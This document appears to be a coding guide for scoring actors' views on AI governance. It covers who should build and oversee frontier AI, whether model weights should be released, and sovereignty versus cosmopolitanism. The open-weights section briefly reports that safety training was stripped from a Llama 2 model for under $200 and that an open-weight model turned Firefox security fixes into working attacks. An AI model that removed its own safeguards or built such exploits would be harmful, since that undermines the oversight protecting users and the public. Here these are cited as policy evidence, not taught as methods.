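Coders need to be especially careful with governments that would be parties to the agreement. "They would cheat" is a belief about feasibility, but "we would never let inspectors in" is a refusal and should be scored under support for binding limits. Low scores among powerful actors don't prove that an agreement is impossible, because their pessimism may be part of what prevents one. If the entries are dated, a coder can at least check whether other actors became more pessimistic after a prominent statement.

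## Scoring who should control frontier AI

Two actors who are equally afraid of AI and both expect states to keep an agreement can still disagree about who should be in charge. Locus of control records who they think should build frontier AI and who they think should oversee the builders. People often treat these as one question, but nationalising the labs is a proposal about who builds, while licensing them is a proposal about oversight. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists proposals for international research hubs separately from those for international governance institutions.

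Overseeing developers means having the power to set rules for them, inspect them or stop them, so a panel that only gives advice does not oversee them.

| Category | Signs that an actor wants it to build | Signs that an actor wants it to oversee |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Wants companies to lead, with the state as a customer or promoter | Relies on voluntary commitments and industry standards |
| A national government | Wants a state project, public ownership or military direction | Wants a national regulator or security agency to set and enforce rules |
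| Allied states | Wants friendly countries to pool chips, money or research | Wants allies to agree on rules and deny technology to outsiders |
| An international body | Wants a joint laboratory that rivals can join | Wants inspectors or regulators who answer to many states, including rivals |
| Many dispersed holders | Wants capable AI in the hands of many people, communities and small firms | Wants users, courts and overlapping bodies to check one another |
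| Nobody | Wants no one to build systems above some level | Opposes any special authority over AI developers |

"Nobody" in the column for who should build frontier AI means the actor wants a halt, while "nobody" in the column for who should oversee it means the actor wants developers left alone.

Coders should enter "many dispersed holders" only if an actor objects to concentration itself. Praise for competition among five large companies counts as "firms". Support for releasing model weights isn't enough, because a company may release them for commercial reasons. A call for democracy may not be enough either. For example, the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* recommends bringing institutions closer to regular people as AI grows more powerful, which is some evidence about oversight but doesn't show who should build frontier AI.

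Two of the categories, "nobody" and "an international body", are close to the outcome that the dimensions should predict, which is support for binding limits. A call for a treaty to halt frontier AI already shows that support, so using it to choose either category would be circular. Better evidence would be whom the actor wants to run safety tests or own the data centres. The categories and the outcome can still differ, since an actor might want international inspectors who only publish what they find, or a binding treaty that each government enforces at home.

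### Trust in states and markets

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that most writing on AI governance uses one of two frames. In the market frame, firms own and govern data, models and computing power as private goods. In the state frame, a regulator imposes rules from above.

An actor may trust markets and states with different tasks, as Dario Amodei does, or distrust both, so these frames do not fit on a single scale from trust in markets to trust in states. Trust is also comparative, since someone with little faith in AI companies may still want them, rather than a defence ministry, to build frontier AI. Coders should therefore score only the arrangement an actor wants, and record what it says about trust as a reason for that position.

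Garrido-Merchán proposes a third frame, the commons, based on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone shares the damage. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users decided who could take what, monitored one another and punished violations, in some cases for centuries. She called a system with several overlapping centres of authority "polycentric".

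Her distinction helps with the "dispersed holders" category, which covers both people who want AI open to everyone without conditions and people who want communities to govern it under shared rules, so a score there needs a note specifying which view is meant. BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers, is one working example of the second kind. But Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters that frontier models need, so a commons is much harder to set up at the frontier than for data or older models.

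### What different proposals would do

**Markets.** Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" clearly proposes market-led development. He wants large companies to build AI as fast as they can, start-ups to compete with them freely, and governments not to protect incumbents through regulation. Existing criminal law would deal with people who misuse AI. He fears that regulation will deprive the world of enormous benefits and that China will win, but he does want the government's help in preventing the second.

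**A national project.** In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its main fear was that China would win the race to AGI. The army ran the original project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the commission suggested long-term contracts and funding for AI and cloud companies, so its proposal implies less state control than the name does.

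In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh argues that a plan for American dominance could work only if the leader has time to make its systems safe, which requires either a large lead or AI that is easy to control, and if other countries eventually benefit. The plan makes most sense to people who think the leader would behave much better than its rivals, or who worry most about misuse once many people have powerful AI. Someone who doubts that the United States would use such power well should reject the plan even if they think China would be worse, unless they see no third option.

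Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes **a coalition of democracies** that would secure the supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries in return for their support. Amodei worries that an authoritarian victory could make tyranny permanent. Under his plan, companies would still build the AI.

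**A joint laboratory.** In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would resemble CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together, except that MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal is meant to reduce the danger that competing developers will lose control of AI. Parikh thinks such a project can work only if its members are not far behind an uncooperative rival and AI progresses slowly enough that no member with access to the model can seize the project.

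**An inspectorate.** In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders at the time, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Companies would keep building AI, but the agency would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers deploy their systems. Parikh adds that enforcement must still work if one country makes an unexpected leap, because that country could otherwise ignore the inspectors. OpenAI's policy agenda of June 2026 was much less definite, so the 2023 proposal is poor evidence of the company's current position.

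**Defence and decentralisation.** Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants people to speed up the kinds that protect without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, secure software and tools for checking information. He fears both a loss of control and a monopoly over AI, and doubts that a single laboratory would stay trustworthy, whoever ran it. In nine polls he ran on X, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by one group, though his followers are not a random sample.

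Parikh argues that d/acc can work only if defences improve faster than attacks and AI progresses gradually enough for society to install the defences. Buterin, the best-known advocate of decentralisation, considers faster progress in "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025) and accepts a central off switch for emergencies. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and the signatures would work for all the machines or none, so nobody could shut down only a rival's.

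**A halt.** The "Statement on Superintelligence", which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, while MIRI's draft treaty assigns that job to a coalition of states. Parikh thinks a pause also needs a clear trigger, a way to stop secret projects as computing gets cheaper, and a safe way to resume. A supporter who can't describe a safe way to resume may have to choose between a permanent ban and a sudden race when the pause ends.

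| Proposal | Builder | Overseer | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Firms | Nobody | Lost benefits |
| US-China commission, 2024 | National government (low confidence) | National government | A rival's victory |
| Amodei, 2024 | Firms | Allied states | Tyranny after a rival's victory |
| MAGIC, 2023 | International body | International body | Loss of control |
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Firms | International body | Loss of control |
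| Buterin, 2023–2025 | Many dispersed holders | Many dispersed holders, with international bodies in an emergency | Tyranny and loss of control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Nobody | No position found | Loss of control |

The table scores proposals, not their authors. Some actors want different arrangements at different times, so a coder should enter each stage separately. Parikh mentions a halt that serves as a bridge to international standards, and a joint laboratory inside a dominant coalition.

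### How many builders, and how many rule-makers

Many people fear both losing control of AI and a concentration of power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to avoid an outcome in which AI "either ends the world or dooms it to permanent techno-oligarchy". Protecting against one danger can increase the other.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are n equally capable developers, each with a small chance a of causing a catastrophe by accident or by letting its model leak. A single developer would have a chance b of using its power to dominate everyone else, and competition reduces that chance to b/n. The total risk is then roughly

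an + b/n

which is lowest when n = √(b/a). If a is 2% and b is 30%, the best number is about four, with a total risk of 15.5%, compared with 32% for one developer and 23% for ten. Somebody who puts b at only 2% should want a single project. Somebody who keeps b at 30% but thinks each developer has only a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe should want ten.

Oversight can change a without changing n. If inspectors reduced a to 0.5%, the best number of developers would rise to about eight and the total risk would fall to 7.75%. But the inspectors could abuse their own power, and if that added more than 7.75 percentage points of risk, the world would be better off without them. A person can therefore want many developers and a single rule-maker, or distrust a single rule-maker as much as a single developer.

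At present, a few companies build frontier AI, while many governments and organisations make rules for it. MAGIC would concentrate both development and rule-making. An inspectorate would concentrate only rule-making, and a national project would concentrate development within one country while leaving other governments to make their own rules. "Centralised" describes all three, so a coder should ask what an actor wants to centralise.

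### One global institution or several

The main academic treatment of centralised rule-making is *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* by Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020). They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They weigh six considerations using the history of trade governance, which is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and environmental governance, which is spread across hundreds of agreements.

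Two considerations, political power and cost, favour centralisation. A single body has more political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Separate bodies can also contradict each other. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. A single body also costs less to attend and staff. Poorer states and civil society groups struggle to send people to many meetings, and each separate body has to hire its own AI experts, who are scarce.

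However, central institutions are slow to create and hard to change. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. A body that covers everything also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit later attempts. Strict rules also keep important states out. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

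The last two considerations, forum shopping and coordination, could count for or against a scattered system. Under such a system, states can forum shop, taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO over the protests of developing countries, but campaigners also escaped a deadlock over landmines by starting a separate treaty process. Separate bodies sometimes learn to coordinate, as regional and bilateral trade deals did before merging into the WTO, though this took decades.

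Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralize. As of late 2026, existing bodies are filling gaps poorly, since the new UN bodies have weak mandates. But both waiting and another 91-month negotiation would take up time.

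The historical cases can't show how much centralisation itself contributes to an institution's power. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO may have been powerful because the United States supported it. A central AI body would be much less powerful without American and Chinese support, even if its structure were the same.

Later work has mostly divided the question into parts or proposed something less ambitious. In 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed considering separate institutions for building scientific consensus, setting standards, sharing access to AI and conducting safety research. The UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel decided in 2024 not to recommend an international AI agency yet, but said one might become necessary. The same year, Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in the journal *International Affairs* that rivalry between states makes a new central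 institution unrealistic and that governments should strengthen the existing network of weak institutions. Their argument is largely about feasibility, so a coder should not assume that everyone who agrees with it would dislike a central body that worked.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government both appealed to safety but disagreed about which of them should decide what was safe. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

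Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first objection could disappear as models improve, but resolving the second would require new laws. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over those decisions.

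On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Days earlier, he had threatened that the government might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

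The government also made a safety argument. A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Officials also worried that hidden guardrails reflecting the company's moral views could endanger soldiers and civilians, as Lawfare reported in July. The Pentagon's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, as summarised in the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

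The California court found little support for the specific fear of sabotage. It found that Anthropic had no way to access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Thayer (2026) makes a stronger case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces uncertainty whenever a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. That would be a problem even if the supplier were completely honest.

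The courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism. The court also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (AP, 2026).

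On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

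Judging by their dispute, the Pentagon and Anthropic would both be scored "firms" on who should build frontier AI. They disagree about its use, which the overseer category doesn't capture unless the coder adds a note. The Pentagon wants the national government alone to decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic accepts the government's authority over operations but wants suppliers to be able to withhold their products from particular uses.

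The Pentagon could reject a supplier's veto but accept a treaty restriction that the US government negotiated, and Anthropic could defend its contract terms while opposing an international inspectorate.

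## Scoring support for open or closed models

Openness measures how far an actor wants developers to publish their models' weights. A developer that does so gives up most of its power to set conditions on a model's use, since anyone can then run the model on their own machines, whether or not they respect the licence. By contrast, Anthropic could attach conditions to Claude because customers need a contract to get it.

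### From closed access to open source

The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights, and users send requests over the internet. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code so that others can study or reproduce them. Some releases fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

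Companies often use "open source" for models that only have open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen prominent "open" releases Mozilla checked in August 2026 included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Chinese usage is similarly loose. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) explains that open-weight models count as open source in a broad sense. Using the phrase "open source" is therefore not enough to earn a 4 on the scale below.

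| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wants developers to keep the weights of capable models closed |
| 1 | Would allow release only to approved researchers, or only of models far behind the frontier |
| 2 | Accepts public release on safety conditions, such as tests or a limit on capability |
| 3 | Wants developers to be free to publish weights, and encourages them to |
| 4 | Wants developers to publish weights, training data and code |
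| No position found | The coder searched and found no view on release |

Only safety conditions lower a score. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, requires firms that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. This requirement doesn't lower the score because it protects Moonshot's income and isn't a safety measure.

The score covers the rules an actor wants for developers in general, and models that existed when the actor spoke. Coders should record two other answers next to it.

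One kind of evidence for an actor's stance is what it does with its own models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, but in August 2025 it also published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss. A company may keep its best model closed simply because it wants to charge for it, so a closed model is poor evidence that the company wants to stop others from publishing theirs.

A separate field records what the actor wants above some level of capability. In a July 2024 essay answering critics of AI safety, Yoshua Bengio wrote that he had long supported open source, but that releasing a sufficiently dangerous system would be a mistake and that company executives should not make the decision alone. In May 2024, Vitalik Buterin took a similar position, calling open models that run on consumer hardware an important hedge against a few companies controlling AI, and favouring regulation only of much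 larger models. Both score 2. Their views on the most powerful models go in the separate field, which coders should leave out when predicting support for binding limits, because including it would make the prediction circular.

### Openness across the risk camps

How much someone fears catastrophe doesn't determine whether they support open models. The table classifies seven actors by how much risk they perceive and by their position on openly releasing the models that existed at the time.

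| | Favours open release | Opposes open release |
|---|---|---|
| Low perceived risk (0 or 1) | Marc Andreessen and a16z (2023), Yann LeCun (2023 to 2026) | Vinod Khosla (2023 to 2024) |
| High perceived risk (2 to 4) | Connor Leahy (2021), Elon Musk (2023 to 2025) | Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) |

According to Hausenloy (2025), Andreessen considers the idea that AI could kill humanity a "category error". In "Why AI Will Save the World", he wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the essay on its website, so a coder can give the firm the same scores, but with lower confidence. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued that people will get most of their information through AI assistants and that a few American companies should not control them. Lambert also counts him among those who want openness for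 the sake of science.

Khosla, also a venture capitalist, was an early investor in OpenAI. He has said that doomers worry about the wrong thing and should fear China far more than a sentient AI. He opposed open release for that reason, and in an argument with Andreessen on X in March 2024 he compared it to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project.

Musk has put the chance of AI "killing everyone" at 10–20%. But in 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he leaned towards open-sourcing AI, and his company xAI later published the weights of two Grok models. On the same podcast that year, Yudkowsky called open-sourcing AI a catastrophe.

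Leahy is a safety researcher who helped found EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. In June 2021, he argued that publishing a large language model would be good for safety because researchers outside the big companies needed one to study, and others would soon build such models anyway. He later co-founded Conjecture and campaigned against superintelligence, so the entry covers only his 2021 position. Lambert still makes the safety argument for openness, but he can't be added to the table without evidence of how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

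Much of the disagreement over open models comes from people fearing different dangers. Published weights help terrorists misuse a model, but they also help small countries and firms escape a monopoly. Rivalry with China is another source of disagreement. Hausenloy describes American security hawks who would keep weights private to slow China down. He thinks that the more officials fear AI itself, the more they lean towards obstructing China rather than racing it.

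### Arguments about release

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards, suspend users or withdraw it. The developer of an open model has no such control over copies that people have already made.

In a 2024 paper on the social impact of open models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging a release by how much it adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. They found that most research on misuse had not measured this. But every developer can compare its model with the one released just before it, so a series of releases could add a great deal of danger even if each adds little.

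One compromise is a waiting period between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before then, British and American government testers found that it performed well below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The eleven days allowed some testing, but the testers had no power to stop the release if the results had been alarming.

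Anyone with a model's weights can also train away its safeguards. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models without damaging its general abilities. Open-weight models have become more capable since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

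Developers can respond by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with text related to biological threats. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack.

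Supporters of release say that it spreads power. Bengio replied in his 2024 essay that whoever has the most computing power gains the most from a published model. Data from Mozilla, which favours openness, partly support him. On a general index of capability, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The cost of computing was also the most common complaint in Mozilla's survey of developers. Release does spread power from a few AI companies to the many firms, universities and governments that can afford servers, but it does much less for individuals.

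Release also lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. Closed developers can invite researchers to examine their models, which allows some public scrutiny without giving attackers the weights, but a company can end that access when the findings embarrass it. Weights alone reveal little about a model's training data, so the argument from scrutiny supports a 4 on the scale, and few developers release that much.

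Finally, openness can reduce dependence on foreign firms. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that companies and governments can customise an open model and run it on their own systems. No foreign supplier can then cut them off, because nobody can recall the weights, but they still depend on somebody for the next version. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A country that adopts these models may only exchange one foreign supplier for another, although it keeps a working model if relations break down.

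### Two meanings of "democratize AI"

According to Gage's glossary, a16z uses "democratize AI" to mean lightly regulated open models, while Mozilla and the AI Populists use it to mean public ownership and access. Under the first meaning, private companies build the models, decide which to release and face few rules. A Swiss consortium came closer to the second meaning when it trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

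Both groups favour open models but disagree about who should build and oversee AI, so their difference belongs under locus of control. Public ownership doesn't require openness, since a government could own a model and keep its weights secret. Communities may also want control over what others do with their data. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence keeping the recordings with the communities that supplied them. A coder who sees "democratize" should look for the owner and the licence before scoring.

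### Meta's changes of position

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" and said that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, a clean break from its Llama family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Zuckerberg said at the time that open models would follow. *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

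Meta changed course again on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops, and promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to compete with Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026).

Lambert includes Meta among the companies with a commercial reason for openness, which is to "commoditize their complements". A company benefits when products that people use alongside its own become cheap. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can gain from cheap AI models that take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) interprets the August release as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware it does not control. The licence for the open version of Muse Spark has a $20 million threshold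 for businesses that sell access to it.

Zuckerberg's public reasons applied equally well in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. This suggests that business reasons determined the timing, although he may also believe the argument about power. Meta mainly changed how it treats its own models. The announcements don't show that it ever wanted to stop other developers from releasing theirs, so a coder should change only the field for Meta's own models, not the general score.

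### American and Chinese policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but instructed agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, on the strategic grounds that American open models could become global standards. In August 2026, the White House went further by exempting American open-weight models from its voluntary vetting of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The vetting covers only closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Xinhua adds that open models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

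The United States is less supportive of open models from China. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In late August 2026, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models over the objections of Nvidia and other companies (Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*). It had not imposed one by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including support for American competitors and limits on government purchases. The United States scores 3 on this evidence, with a note that its support depends on who built the model.

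China's leaders promote open models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", in Fudan University's translation. *坚持开放共赢 驱动创新发展* (Zhang, Zhou and Shao, 2026) reports that he put openness first among four proposals for governing AI, and that people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Chinese companies lead in open models, so the government has an interest in their spread.

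In October 2026, a forum in the Chinese city of Xiong'an issued a document known in English as the "Xiong'an Vision". The official text, in Xinhua's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026), is a statement by participants from 97 countries and international organisations, though Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, treats it as a Chinese government position. In the seventh point, the participants call for a jointly built open-source ecosystem, developed "responsibly", and for wider access to AI technology. They also say there that AI must always remain under human control, but they don't say whether any model would be too dangerous to release.

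*Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026) reports that the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the forum and that China's foreign minister gave the keynote speech. The text therefore probably suits Beijing, but Xi's speech is better evidence of government policy. China scores 3, with medium confidence because "open source" is a loose term in these statements.

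### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index. The gap therefore grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The figures also exclude stronger models that laboratories have not released.

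Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October.

Defenders can thus expect a few months between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed product and its appearing in a model anyone can download. A ban on open releases that covered only American developers would hardly lengthen that period, because the best Chinese open model is 84 days ahead of the best American one by Raschka's figures. Actors who want to keep dangerous weights off the internet need China's cooperation, so how feasible they think that cooperation is matters as much as their score for openness.

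## Scoring sovereignty against cosmopolitanism

Governments with opposite policies on AI all claim to defend sovereignty. Three did so at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Michael Kratsios, for the United States, contrasted "the independence and sovereignty of nations" with centralised control. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, named sovereignty as the first concern that the UN's Global Dialogue must address, by which he meant a country's control over its own data. Russia's representative supported a coordinating role for the UN, as long as it respected state sovereignty. Classifying the three speeches by whether they mention sovereignty would group the United States, the strongest opponent of UN governance, with two governments that want the UN involved.

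### Three meanings of sovereignty

In arguments about AI, "sovereignty" can mean freedom from outside rules, so that no foreign government or international body decides what a country may build or use. It can also mean technological self-reliance, which is having chips, data centres, data and models that no foreigner can take away. A third meaning is an equal voice, which is taking part in writing the rules on the same terms as richer states.

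A state can want an equal voice without wanting freedom from outside rules. At the same debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global governance framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do with their power over AI. He also wanted the UN to correct the imbalance in who develops and regulates AI. A framework that every state could ignore would not limit anyone, so his demand makes sense only if outside rules can be legitimate. Sierra Leone also has little freedom to lose, because it already depends on technology that foreigners design and regulate.

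Russia's stance draws on both sovereignty and cosmopolitanism. According to Xinhua, its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue must be inclusive and based on consensus. This would give Russia an equal voice in talks that could not bind it.

A coder can tell the claims apart by asking how the actor would respond in three cases. An actor that would not obey a rule it had voted against is claiming freedom. Turning down a better foreign system because the seller could switch it off points to self-reliance, and objecting to a sensible rule only because others had written it points to an equal voice.

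### The cosmopolitan pole

In his 1992 essay "Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty", the philosopher Thomas Pogge described the core of cosmopolitanism as the view that individuals, rather than states, are what ultimately matters, that they all count equally, and that they should matter to everyone, including foreigners. He separated this moral view from the legal proposal that everybody should live under common institutions. A person can accept the moral view and reject the legal proposal, for instance because they think separate states protect people best.

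AI gives cosmopolitans a strong argument, because a catastrophe would also harm people outside the country that caused it. If an American project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be about 82 million people, of whom about 3.4 million (4%) would be Americans. A government that counted only its own citizens would ignore about 96% of the expected deaths when deciding whether to go ahead.

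The main objection is that an authority strong enough to stop such a project might also be strong enough to oppress people, who would have nowhere else to go. Immanuel Kant wanted a federation of free states partly because he thought a single world monarchy would end in "soulless despotism". Kratsios made a similar point when he warned the Security Council that centralisation increases the danger of tyranny. The objection is serious whatever Kratsios's motives, and a cosmopolitan has to answer it by proposing courts, limited powers or some other check on the authority.

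Giving states an equal voice is different from giving people equal weight. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so a Tuvaluan has more than 100,000 times the weight of an Indian there. A demand for an equal voice for states therefore does not raise an actor's score on the scale below.

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
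| 0 | Rejects outside courts, inspectors and binding decisions on principle |
| 1 | Accepts obligations case by case, and puts non-interference or national self-determination first when they conflict |
| 2 | Accepts that an outside body may override a state in a few fields or in named emergencies |
| 3 | Accepts binding decisions by outside bodies in many fields, including decisions it opposed |
| 4 | Holds that everyone's interests count equally and that an authority above states should prevail over any of them, its own included |
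| No position found | The coder searched and found no view on authority above the state |

To avoid circular scores, coders should use only evidence from outside AI. If an actor gives speeches about AI, coders should record in a note which of the three claims it makes. They should treat votes on AI, such as the UN's 79–57 vote in November 2026, only as evidence about the outcome. The scale measures attitudes to authority, so coders should also use a note to record when an actor holds only Pogge's moral view.

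### Six stances

The United States makes the broadest claim to freedom. A month after the Security Council debate, its diplomats told another UN meeting that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty" (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios said the next day that countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

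American officials also have their own version of self-reliance. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios called complete self-containment unrealistic for any country. He said "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available, which American companies would supply: "They build it; it's yours." In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offered partners "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than control over every layer of the supply chain (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

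When Helberg spoke on 25 June, the Commerce Department was still barring foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Such a ban cuts off customers who rent access to a closed model, so the value of the American offer depends on what the customer owns. Partners may also import American rules along with the hardware. CSIS notes that the July 2025 executive order on AI exports is meant to promote worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models.

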